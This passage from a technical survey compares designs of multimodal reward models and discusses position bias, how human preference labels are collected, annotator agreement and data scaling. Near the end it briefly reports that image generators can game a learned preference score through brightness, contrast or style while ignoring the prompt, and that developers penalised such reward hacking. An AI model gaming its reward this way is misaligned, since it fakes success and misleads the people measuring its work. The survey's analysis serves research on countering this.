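With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring beat separate scoring on every test, by 10.8 points on average. That gap probably overstates the advantage of joint scoring, because the separate version scored lower than the backbone did without reward training (59.7). Something other than not comparing the answers may have hurt that run.

The results for Qwen3-VL-4B are more informative because its separate version was a stronger competitor. Separate scoring did better on the three pairwise tests about images, by 2.3 to 4.1 points. Joint scoring did better on video and on both best-of-four tests, by 6.8 to 9.2 points. The best-of-four gains make some sense, since the joint loss can train the model to pick one answer out of several. But the two versions used different losses on any sample with more than two answers, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain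 came from letting the model compare answers.

Joint scoring is faster because it processes the image or video once, while separate scoring processes it again for every answer. Suppose a video and a question take up 12,000 tokens and each of four answers takes 150. Separate scoring processes 48,600 tokens and joint scoring 12,600, a ratio of 3.9. If an image and a question take up 1,000 tokens and each of the four answers 400, the totals are 5,600 and 2,600, and the ratio is only 2.2. Yang and colleagues measured similar differences in speed with Molmo2-4B. With four answers, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast on video and about twice as fast on images. With two answers, it was about 1.9 times as fast.

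These figures compare one joint pass with N complete separate passes. A developer could narrow the gap by processing the prompt once and reusing the stored result for each answer, since the prompt comes first and its hidden states do not depend on what follows.

### How generative judges learn to give verdicts

A vision-language model can compare two answers when prompted, without special training. To improve its judgments, developers can fine-tune it as they would for any other writing task. In the simplest version, as *MSRL* describes it, the input contains the prompt and answers A and B, and the loss is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct letter.

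In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to write reasons as well as verdicts. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, on 113,000 examples. In about 73,000 of these, the task is to score a single answer, and GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the reasons. In the other 40,000, the task is to choose between two answers. The preferences for these came from existing datasets, about 15,000 from human choices or corrections and the rest from GPT-4V's ratings, and GPT-4o wrote a reason to fit each one. The training loss covers both the verdict and the reasons. On 2,000 human comparisons from WildVision, this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, excluding ties, from 64.0 to 72.2 percent. The 72-billion-parameter model improved less, from 70.8 to 73.6 percent, about level with GPT-4o's 73.4.

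When LLaVA-Critic compares two answers, it gives the verdict before the reasons. It generates text in order, so the verdict can't depend on the written reasons, though they may still help a person check the verdict.

In *R1-Reward* (2025), the judge model writes out its reasoning about both answers, then ends with "1" or "2". Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of such reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for their own data. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge itself as the policy.

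MSRL's reinforcement learning is an example of this second stage. For each comparison, the judge writes eight outputs. An output earns one point for following the required format and another if its verdict matches the preference label. If all eight follow the format and six match the label, those six earn 2 points each, the other two earn 1, and the average is 1.75. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This stage needs only preference labels, so nobody has to write example reasoning for it. MSRL could therefore train on 400,000 text-only comparisons before moving on to 20,000 with captions in place of the pictures and 20,000 with the actual images and videos.

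These points depend on the verdict and the format but not on the reasoning, so with only two options, a judge can reason badly and still be right half the time. R1-Reward's training, called StableReinforce, adds a consistency reward because the written reasoning and the final verdict did not always agree. It also filters and clips extreme values that made training unstable, and makes the comparisons harder as training goes on.

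A judge that answers in words can also fail to give a usable verdict, which can't happen with a reward head. Xiong and colleagues report no pairwise result for Prometheus-Vision, an earlier judge model, because it could not follow the instructions for comparing two answers.

### What does a critique add to a score?

*MM-RLHF* (2025) uses a reward model that writes a critique of a single answer before a reward head scores it. For the answer about the woman, the critique might note that the motorcycle is parked and has no rider. The head can then use this written statement of the error instead of finding the error in the hidden states of the image and the answer. *MM-RLHF* also argues that people cannot tell how an ordinary scalar model arrives at its score, and that a critique makes this easier to understand.

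So far, there is less evidence that critiques improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a critique-based reward model and an ordinary scalar model on the same preference data. The critique model scored 62.8 percent on VL-RewardBench, and the scalar model scored 75.6. On Multimodal RewardBench they scored almost the same, at 63.9 and 64.5. The critique model did much better in the safety category, at 78.5 percent against 42.9, but worse in most of the others.

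The quality of the critiques may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on critiques written by GPT-4o. The original MM-RLHF model was trained on human-annotated critiques, and they say it performed slightly better. If the model wrongly writes that the motorcycle has a rider, the head receives that false statement in addition to any errors from the backbone. The critique adds information only when it contains something correct that the head could not have worked out without it.

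Developers can also make a scalar model easier to interpret without having it generate text. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, which scores each answer separately on 21 qualities, such as object counting and harmful content. Part of the model uses the prompt to choose and weight the three most relevant qualities, and the final score is their weighted sum. For the motorcycle question, a low score on one quality would at least show what kind of fault the model had found. With 200,000 training samples, VL-MDR averaged 70.0 percent over the categories of VL-RewardBench, compared with 60.9 for a single-score version. About half of that gain remained when Chen and colleagues kept the 21 scores but removed the preference labels for individual qualities. Three large vision-language models produced those labels, so training VL-MDR involves a labeling step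 that a single-score model doesn't need.

### When does the order of the answers matter?

A model that scores each answer separately gives an answer the same score regardless of the other answers, because its input doesn't include them. Models that score answers together or in words can't guarantee this when they put several answers into one sequence.

In joint scoring, the order of the answers affects their scores because the model scores the first answer without any information about the others, while the last answer's score can draw on all of them. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training so that the model could not learn to favour a position. This removes one cause of bias, but an answer's score can still change with its position. They don't report reordering the answers and scoring them again, so the size of the effect in their model is unknown.

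Models that compare answers in pairs can change their preference when the answers swap places. *AesRM* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, found that UniRM, a general reward model, did this with 29.9 percent of pairs on one test and 10.4 percent on another. When the preference changes, the model is right in exactly one of the two orders. With a random order, UniRM would therefore score about 85 percent on the first test even if it judged all the remaining pairs correctly.

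The bias often favours the answer shown first. *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports this for its own multimodal judges in a comparison with human choices. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that text-only judges picked whichever answer came first, in both orders, in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2 percent. Their verdicts were consistent across the two orders in only 64.8 percent of comparisons.

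Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem, because a judge that always picks the first answer will still be right about half the time if the order is random. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) therefore also uses pair accuracy, a stricter measure that counts a comparison as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so always picking the first answer scores zero.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. When Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to rank five answers to each question, they ran all 20 ordered pairs instead of the 10 unordered ones, then added up each answer's advantage over the others. This cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of comparisons. For a joint scorer with two answers, a second pass in the reverse order would cancel nearly all of the speed gain over separate scoring. Four answers have 24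 possible orders, so a developer could only average over a sample of them.

### Are verdicts in words more accurate than scores?

Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches using the same backbone and preference pairs as in their test of reward heads. Their scalar model scored answers separately. One generative judge output only "1" or "2", following the format of ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL, and another wrote out its reasoning first, as R1-Reward does. The table shows the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench separately from the average of the other six.

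| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety category only | Other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scalar model | 75.6 | 64.5 | 42.9 | 68.1 |
| Critique, then score | 62.8 | 63.9 | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Judge, verdict only, no training | 53.1 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Judge, verdict only, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 68.3 |
| Judge with reasoning, fine-tuned | 64.1 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 68.6 |
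| R1-Reward, with reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.3 |

Almost all of the two fine-tuned judges' lead over the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench comes from the safety category. Without it, all three score between 68.1 and 68.6. The scalar model scored 42.9 percent on safety, which is worse than guessing, but the untrained judge reached 77.6, so the backbone already had much of the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues believe that a scalar model could catch up on safety and coding with more training data in those areas. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest treating safety results with caution, because answer length strongly affected theirs.

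Reinforcement learning seems to matter more than writing out the reasoning. R1-Reward scored 10.7 points higher on the other six categories than the judge trained only on examples of reasoning. However, its averages on the two tests are identical to those Yang and colleagues quote from the original R1-Reward paper, so they probably come from the released model rather than a new run under the same conditions. R1-Reward still scored below the scalar model on VL-RewardBench, mainly because it scored 64.8 percent on general questions, compared with the scalar model's 79.8. It scored higher on hallucination, with 85.7 percent against 78.4.

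MSRL also compares scalar and generative models trained on the same multimodal data. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the scalar model was slightly better on both VL-RewardBench (61.2 percent against 60.5) and Multimodal RewardBench (71.2 against 69.3). With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the generative model was better on both, scoring 66.6 against 64.3 and 76.2 against 74.9. Larger models may benefit more from judging in words, but the differences are small enough that retraining could reverse them. Neither study included a joint scorer.

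The difference in computing time is clearer. Chen and colleagues measured how long several 7-billion-parameter reward models took to process all of VL-RewardBench on one GPU. Skywork-VL Reward and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, which score answers separately, took 0.22 and 0.27 hours. Three generative models took between 0.40 and 0.52 hours, and the slowest was one that writes out its reasoning. The generative models took only about twice as long because each test item has just two answers and every model has to process the images. Ranking more answers widens the gap, since the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers.

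A judge could avoid making many pairwise comparisons by choosing among all the answers at once. Yang and colleagues tried this with four answers per question. GPT-5 scored 87.5 percent on the image test, about the same as its 87.1 percent with pairwise comparisons. R1-Reward fell from 58.8 to 40.0 percent, probably because it had been trained only to choose between two answers.

### Which design suits which use?

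Data filtering needs a score for each example on its own, which favours separate scoring. A joint score can change with the other answers in the sequence, and a pairwise verdict gives no score. Even separate Bradley-Terry scores are hard to compare across prompts, because their zero point is uncertain. A judge such as LLaVA-Critic can grade single answers against written criteria, which ties the scores to a stated standard, but it takes longer.

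For best-of-N selection, the case for joint scoring is strongest when the prompts contain video and there are up to four answers. In that setting, it was faster and more accurate with both backbones. Yang and colleagues measured its speed with up to 16 answers but its accuracy with only up to four, so a developer who wants to choose among more than four should test its accuracy first. For two answers about an image, the evidence is mixed, and separate scoring avoids any effect of answer order.

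Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the policy produces, so scoring speed matters. This is partly why Zhang and colleagues chose to further develop the scalar model, which scores each answer separately. Joint scoring is an option if the algorithm samples several answers to each prompt, as GRPO does, but with only one answer there is nothing to compare.

Generative judges are easier to justify for smaller jobs, such as labelling a few thousand preference pairs or checking answers about code and safety, where R1-Reward did far better than the scalar model. A person can read the judge's reasons and check doubtful cases. The developer should budget for running each comparison in both orders, and can send pairs whose verdict changes to a human annotator.

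## How are human comparisons collected, and how far do people agree?

A preference label records only which answer a person chose, so what a reward model learns from it depends on who made the choice, what instructions they followed and which answers they compared.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

Sun and colleagues built the 10,000 comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF from conversations about pictures that they had held back from earlier training. For each conversation, their fine-tuned model generated new versions of the last reply at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0.7, the model raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.64 and 0.36. At a temperature near zero, the model would pick the most likely token every time, so the replies would be identical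 and there would be nothing to compare.

A crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, then looked at the picture, the conversation and two replies, and judged which reply had fewer hallucinations. Only workers who called this a tie also judged which reply was more helpful or less incorrect.

The first question decides the motorcycle pair, because one answer describes a rider who isn't in the picture. It can also outweigh helpfulness. For the Houston photograph, the reply that names the baggage claim area is more informative than the one that just says "an airport", but the shorter reply wins if the worker decides the picture doesn't support that detail.

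Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on all the labels. The Bradley-Terry loss treats a win on truthfulness the same as a win on helpfulness, so the model has to learn from many examples that one matters more than the other. They mention a separate honesty model as a possible next step.

The labels cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that pays for 72 seconds of work, which is enough to notice that nobody is on the motorcycle but not much time to check every claim in a long description.

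### Ranking several answers at once

The *MM-RLHF* team spent longer on each question. They started with a pool of more than 10 million and kept about 30,000. To keep the selection varied, they grouped the images by similarity and sampled from every group. They also raised the share of image questions that call for long answers from 12 to 40 percent. The final set includes about 4,200 video questions and 2,000 safety questions.

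More than 50 annotators evaluated the answers over two months. They scored each answer on a five-point scale for faithfulness to the picture, helpfulness and ethics (safety, privacy and fairness). They wrote a short reason for each score, then ranked all the answers to each question and explained the ranking. Eight researchers in the field checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples.

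A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, which is how 30,000 questions could produce more than 120,000 comparisons. Pairs from the same question reuse its picture and answers, so they contain less independent information than the same number of comparisons on separate questions.

Ranking also spreads the reading time over several pairs. A question with long answers takes over eight minutes on average according to the paper's main text, but six according to its appendix. At $15 an hour, again an assumed wage, eight minutes costs $2, or 33 cents for each of six pairs. This is close to the price of a LLaVA-RLHF label, although it leaves out the researchers' checks.

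### Votes from public arenas

In a public arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for whichever of two models' outputs they prefer. Arena (2026), which runs one such site, had counted 5,367,560 votes on generated images by June 3, 2026. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the roughly 5 million such votes that remained after filtering out careless voters and low-quality prompts. If both counts describe roughly the same pool, the filter removed only a small part of it. This comparison is rough, because the leaderboard lists 66 models and the training data covers more than 100.

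Arena votes have an advantage over crowdwork because the voter usually wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted. But nobody tells voters what to look for or penalises careless votes. Arena also analysed more than 4 million prompts and warned that underspecified or malformed ones add noise that can distort its rankings. Someone who types only "logo" has little to check the images against, so their vote will mostly reflect taste.

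Earlier collections of judgments on generated images relied on annotators. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, gathered 137,000 comparisons from experts, who both rated and ranked the images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, released 1.17 million. Collections of judgments on text answers are much smaller:

| Collection | What people compared | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
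| WildVision votes used by Yang and colleagues | Answers about images | 7,198 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Answers about images | 10,000 |
| MR²Bench-Video | Answers about videos | 94,000 |
| MM-RLHF | Answers about images and videos | More than 120,000 |
| ImageReward | Generated images | 137,000 |
| HPSv3 | Generated images | 1.17 million |
| Arena votes, after filtering | Generated images | About 5 million |

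The difference is probably due to effort. Most people can choose between two pictures at a glance, but to choose between two paragraphs about a picture, they have to read both and look back at the picture. The WildVision votes made up less than 2 percent of the samples Yang and colleagues used to train their reward model, so arena votes are still a minor source for this kind of task.

### Removing contradictory labels

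When different people judge different pairs of answers, their combined choices can be circular. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits every choice.

To build MR²Bench-Video, Yang and colleagues collected answers from 19 models to 497 questions about videos, and 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 judgments. For each judgment, a worker watched a video, read two answers side by side and chose one or declared a tie. Yang and colleagues had to deal with many cycles in these judgments, where answer A was preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

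To turn these judgments into rankings, Yang and colleagues made a graph for each annotator, with answers as points and an arrow from the preferred answer to the other in each comparison. They merged these graphs into one with 57,998 arrows. They then removed cycles with a greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step without searching all the combinations. This removed 12,962 arrows, or 22 percent, and left 45,036. They ordered the answers so that every remaining arrow pointed from a higher-ranked answer to a lower one.

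In the smallest cycle, deleting any one of the three arrows solves the problem, but the choice decides the winner:

| Choice removed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

MR²Bench-Video has few repeated votes, so vote counts give little help in choosing which arrow to drop. Each question has 19 answers, which form 171 pairs, so the 497 questions give about 85,000 pairs. The 94,000 judgments average only 1.1 per pair. Some of the deleted arrows were probably correct.

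The 22 percent should be compared with a maximum of 50 percent, because removing cycles never requires deleting more than half of a graph's arrows. For any order of the points, either that order or its reverse agrees with at least half the arrows. The figure is also not an error rate, since cycles can form without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three people rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Removing an arrow from this cycle deletes a real majority preference.

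Other errors remain because they cause no cycle. If someone wrongly prefers the worst of 19 answers to the best, that choice will almost certainly conflict with their other choices, but swapping two adjacent answers in the ranking creates no conflict. The remaining errors are therefore likely to be concentrated among close answers.

The MM-RLHF procedure avoids cycles within a question because a single person's ranking can't contain one. This makes the data more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because an annotator who is unsure about two answers still has to rank them, and the pairs used to train a reward model don't record which rankings were confident and which were guesses.

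### How often do two people agree?

The agreement rate is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators pick the same answer. If a fraction p of people prefer answer A, two of them agree when both choose A or both choose B:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement between two annotators rises slowly as the score difference grows. For the motorcycle pair, whose scores differ by 0.8, 69 annotators in 100 would choose the better answer, but two annotators chosen at random would agree only 57 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other score differences, and how often a majority of three annotators would pick the more popular answer.

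| Score difference | People who choose the more popular answer | Two people agree | Majority of three picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 57% | 77% |
| 1.65 | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 91% | 99% |

For text, the InstructGPT team's labellers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, and a separate group whose labels the team did not use for training agreed on about 77 percent. These rates may not hold for images and video, where annotators also have to check each answer against what they see. Yang and colleagues don't report an agreement rate for their video judgments, and with an average of 1.1 judgments per pair, few pairs had two annotators to compare.

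The same agreement rate can also describe very different datasets. Agreement of 73 percent could mean that every pair is moderately hard, with 84 percent of people choosing the same answer, or that everyone agrees on 46 percent of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 54 percent. Asking three people instead of one would settle most of the uncertainty in the first dataset but would not help with more than half of the pairs in the second. These cases are easier to tell apart when developers report agreement separately for each task, such as counting objects or describing a scene.

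In MM-RLHF, the annotators' written comments were mostly consistent with their rankings. When the reward model received these comments in place of the critiques it normally writes, it ranked about 90 percent of pairs correctly on a test of 170 pairs from the dataset. This result doesn't show that different annotators agree, because the comments and rankings came from the same annotation process. A second annotator could have written different comments and reached the opposite ranking.

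Some teams keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. *RubricRM* (2026) describes mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, a test built from public votes on generated images. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the team kept those where all three agreed with each other and with the original label. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes close comparisons, so the remaining test would be easier than the original. If each person had an 84 percent chance of choosing the more popular image, all four labels would match on only half of the pairs, even if everyone had judged carefully.

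### Why people disagree

Some disagreement comes from errors that are hard to see. *MM-RLHF* reports that even skilled annotators struggle to compare long answers that differ in only a few details. For example, two long descriptions of a street may give the same details, except that one gets the colour of a sign wrong. An annotator who misses the error will choose on style or completeness, while one who spots it will probably choose the accurate description. More time or a second annotator can help in such cases because the sign's colour can be checked.

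Annotators' expertise matters when a question is faulty. One geometry problem in the MM-RLHF data doesn't include enough information to calculate the requested side length, but two models tried to solve it anyway. An annotator who doesn't know enough geometry to see this might reward the most convincing attempt. In another example, several models answered a question about a detail that isn't in the picture. The dataset's annotators caught both problems, which suggests that the training and review were worthwhile, at least for questions like these.

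Some disagreements are differences in taste, such as how much detail people want in an answer, and no fact would settle them. They are probably more common with generated images, because much of the choice is about composition and style. Extra votes on a pair of answers that divides people by taste give a better estimate of how many prefer each one, but they don't make the minority wrong. Filtering for unanimous labels would remove these pairs and make people's tastes look more uniform than they are.

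People disagree more when they can't declare a tie. If two answers are equally good, annotators have to pick one for some minor reason, and agreement on that pair falls towards 50 percent.

### What decides the lesson of a label?

The source of the answers determines which mistakes the reward model learns about. In LLaVA-RLHF, the model that wrote the answers was the starting point for the policy, so the comparisons contained the kinds of hallucination that the reward model would have to catch. The MM-RLHF answers came from strong models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters, so they probably contain subtler errors than a 7-billion-parameter policy would make. A developer who trains a small policy with a reward model trained on answers like these may want to add comparisons of that policy's own answers.

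Mixing answers from many models covers more kinds of mistake, but if one model usually wins and has a recognisable style, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to favour that style without using the image.

When one answer is far better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it, so the label is reliable, but the pair soon loses its influence on training. Pairs that are close in quality influence training for longer, though their labels are noisier. A useful dataset probably needs both kinds. Ma and colleagues covered a wide range of quality by combining images from recent models with photographs of low to high quality.

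How ties are handled also changes the data. *RubricRM* leaves out ties and pairs in which both images are bad. The remaining pairs have clear labels, but a reward model trained only on them would never learn to give two equally good answers the same score. A developer could keep ties by averaging the Bradley-Terry losses for the two possible winners. That average is 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 0.77 when they differ by 0.8, so training would pull the scores together.

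In MM-RLHF, annotators turned ties into pairs with a clear winner. If all the answers to a question were poor, they wrote a correct one, and if the answers were equally good, they added errors to one of them. For the impossible geometry problem, a person could write that the side's length can't be determined, which perhaps none of the models would say. But the human-written answer always wins its pair, so the reward model could learn to prefer human writing. Deliberate errors may also differ from the errors models make.

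Annotators can record more than which answer they prefer. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3.1 gave seven-point ratings and could edit the chosen answer. It also describes M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 examples with hallucinations labelled clause by clause. If one sentence in a six-sentence description of the motorcycle photograph wrongly mentions a rider, a clause-level label identifies the error. A preference label records only that the whole description lost, so the reward model needs many other comparisons to learn why.

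A similar loss of information occurs when one label covers several criteria. The LLaVA-RLHF instructions put truthfulness first, so two workers who find the same hallucinations should usually choose the same answer. The MM-RLHF guidelines ask annotators to consider all the criteria in the overall ranking but don't fix an order of priority. Two people could therefore give identical scores on every criterion and still rank the answers differently, for example when one answer has a trivial error but is otherwise much more useful. The separate scores show where this happens, and a developer could use them to train a model for each criterion.

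Votes on generated images usually combine all aspects of quality into one choice. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that an image model can raise a single score learned from such votes through brightness, contrast or an attractive style while ignoring parts of the prompt. The reward model trained on Arena votes also captures general visual appeal without explicitly checking whether the image follows the prompt. To make it less sensitive to such features, its developers varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise. When they trained image generators, they combined the preference score with separate scores for including what the prompt asked for and for leaving out unwanted additions. They also penalized known forms of reward hacking.

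## How many human comparisons are needed?

Developers have trained multimodal reward models on as few as 10,000 human comparisons and on more than 400,000 samples from mixed sources. The table separates data about images and video from text-only data. It also separates human preferences from those that came wholly or partly from AI models.

| Reward model | Images and video, preferences from people | Images and video, preferences from AI models or mixed sources | Text only |
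|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 pairs | – | – |
| MM-RLHF | More than 120,000 pairs | – | – |
| LLaVA-Critic | About 15,000 pairs | About 98,000 examples | – |
| Molmo2-4B model | 23,519 samples | 201,364 samples | 211,552 samples |

The last row is the sum of the ten datasets that Yang and colleagues list for their 436,435 samples. Only two, MM-RLHF (16,321 samples) and the WildVision votes (7,198), consist entirely of human judgments about images or video, and together they make up 5 percent of the total. AI models supplied the preferences in RLAIF-V and VLFeedback, which contribute about 64,000 samples each. Nearly half of the training set has no images or video.

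A sample can also contain more than one pair. In this training set, 35 percent of the samples have more than two answers. VLFeedback has four answers per sample, which form six pairs, so its 63,448 samples contain about 381,000 pairs. The text-only dataset Nectar has seven answers per sample, so its 47,862 samples contain about a million pairs. Counting pairs would make the training set look several times larger, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

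The dataset sizes that developers used may be far from what they needed. Yang and colleagues combined datasets that other teams had already built, and Zhang and colleagues used about 200,000 pairs to compare reward heads. Neither choice shows whether half the data would have worked as well. Testing that requires training on half the data and measuring accuracy on the same held-out pairs. Most published learning curves for reward models, which plot accuracy against the amount of training data, come from text.

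### Learning curves for text-only reward models

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. People compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and used the other 5,500 only for evaluation. They then varied the amount of training data and the size of the reward model, up to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of the comparisons but by only about 0.4 points with each doubling of the parameters, and the trend for parameters was noisier.

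In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare summaries. They found a smaller gain of about 1.1 points each time the number of comparisons doubled.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published a formula. They worked at Anthropic and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on conversations in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. For this data, accuracy roughly followed

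accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and the base more than doubles or halves the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues give log(64) as about 4.2, which is correct for the natural logarithm, while the base-10 value would be 1.8. Their conversion between reward scores and Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, also works only with natural logarithms. With that base, doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 points. With base 10, it would add less than half a point.

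The table applies the formula to two model sizes. The parameter term is zero in the first column and 0.007 × log(0.04), or −2.3 points, in the second.

| Comparisons | 100 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.9% | 66.6% |
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| 640,000 | 75.1% | 72.9% |

Each row has eight times as many comparisons as the one above and gains 3.1 points. The first step takes 70,000 more comparisons and the second takes 560,000 more. The last row is an extrapolation, because the helpfulness data used for the fit contained only about 96,000 comparisons. The first column also goes somewhat beyond the largest model that Bai and colleagues trained.

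The formula also estimates how many more comparisons would make up for a smaller model. Halving the number of parameters lowers the score by 0.5 points, which about 38 percent more comparisons would offset. Offsetting a drop from 100 billion parameters to 4 billion would take about 4.5 times as many. This suggests that a developer with a small backbone needs more comparisons, but parameter counts are a rough guide across generations of models, because a 4-billion-parameter model released in 2026 has had much better pretraining than one of that size from 2022.

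Accuracy grew slowly in all three sets of experiments, with each further point requiring more data than the last, but the rate varied. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons would add about 3 points at the rate Bai and colleagues found and more than 5 at WebGPT's.

Differences in the labels may explain part of this. WebGPT's annotators could check each claim against a quoted source, and Nakano and colleagues argue that this improves agreement between labellers and so makes the data more efficient. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves, and found that crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. They also trained their reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any of the project's human labels. A model that can already rank answers to some extent has less to learn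 from the first few thousand labels, which would flatten the curve.

The shape of the curve can also change with the data. When Bai and colleagues trained the same models on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, they found no simple trend. The curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suggested that this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

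Human labels are too expensive for many of these experiments, so some researchers use a large reward model as the annotator. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this for text, training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on pairs of answers labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The training sets contain 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for every prompt, so they cover between 2 and 1,000 prompts. Most human datasets have many more prompts and only a few comparisons for each. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm fits the results well, but the results measure how much the selected answers improve according to the large model, so they can't be converted into ranking accuracy.

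### What happens when a multimodal reward model gets more data?

Yang and colleagues trained their Molmo2-4B reward model once on 73,000 samples and once on the full 436,000, using the same adapter rank, learning rate and number of epochs. The table also includes scores for the original Molmo2-4B, which judged pairs of answers in words.

| Test | No reward training | 73,000 samples | 436,000 samples |
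|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 59.6 | 62.1 | 82.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.8 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 73.5 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| VideoRewardBench | 58.2 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| MR²Bench-Image, best of four | 61.7 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| MR²Bench-Video, best of four | 43.2 | 47.1 | 50.7 |
| Average | 59.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 |

The average rose by 6.4 points with six times as much data (about 2.6 doublings). This is 2.5 points per doubling, more than in any of the text experiments. However, VL-RewardBench accounts for half of the gain. The average of the other five tests rose from 65.3 to 69.0, or 1.4 points per doubling, which is within the range of the text experiments.

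The 20-point rise on VL-RewardBench may not be an effect of quantity. The full training set includes 64,097 samples from RLAIF-V, a dataset that overlaps with some of the test's pairs. The smaller training set may also have had a different mix of sources. Yang and colleagues call it a subset of the full data without listing its contents, but the samples from MM-RLHF and LLaVA-Critic add up to 72,956. If the subset contained only those two datasets, the larger run added all of the text-only data and four new sources of multimodal preferences. The rise would then reflect the broader mix of data as much as the larger amount.

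On Multimodal RewardBench, the first 73,000 samples produced all of the improvement, and the next 363,000 added nothing. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has 170 pairs from the same project as the MM-RLHF training data, adding those 363,000 samples increased the number of correctly judged pairs by about six. On MR²Bench-Image, the reward model trained on 73,000 samples scored 9.2 points lower than the untrained judge, which answers in words. Training on all 436,000 samples raised the score to 0.8 points above the untrained judge's, a difference of two questions out of 240. The reward model is also much faster than the untrained judge.

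The comparison also covers only one backbone. Yang and colleagues' main results for Qwen3-VL-4B are almost identical to those they report for the 73,000-sample subset, so they probably never trained that model on the full data. Two data points for one model can't show whether the gains from more data are steady, shrinking or about to end.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs. They trained a linear head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, using captions paired with altered copies. Quadrupling the number of pairs changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The gain per doubling that Nakano and colleagues found would have raised it by 3.6 points. Li and colleagues' standard training run uses 256 pairs at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in total. With 15,000 pairs, the run uses each one three or four times, so a larger collection mainly replaces repeats with new pairs. Training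 for twice as many steps also made little difference.

A head with only 2,048 weights may learn all it can from a few thousand pairs. Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy on 674 test pairs while they trained the whole language model. With comparisons from RLAIF-V, accuracy levelled off within the first 250 steps. By then the model had been shown 64,000 pairs, counting repeats, or about four passes through a set of 15,000. The plateau could therefore mean either that the model had learned all it could from this type of data or that it had run out of new examples.

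Other changes had a larger effect than quadrupling the data. With 15,000 pairs and a frozen backbone, replacing the RLAIF-V comparisons with altered captions raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the five categories Li and colleagues consider most informative. The 11-point gain from fine-tuning the language model also came without extra pairs. If adding data no longer improves accuracy much, it is worth trying changes like these before paying for more labels of the same type.

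### Why can more pairs fail to help?

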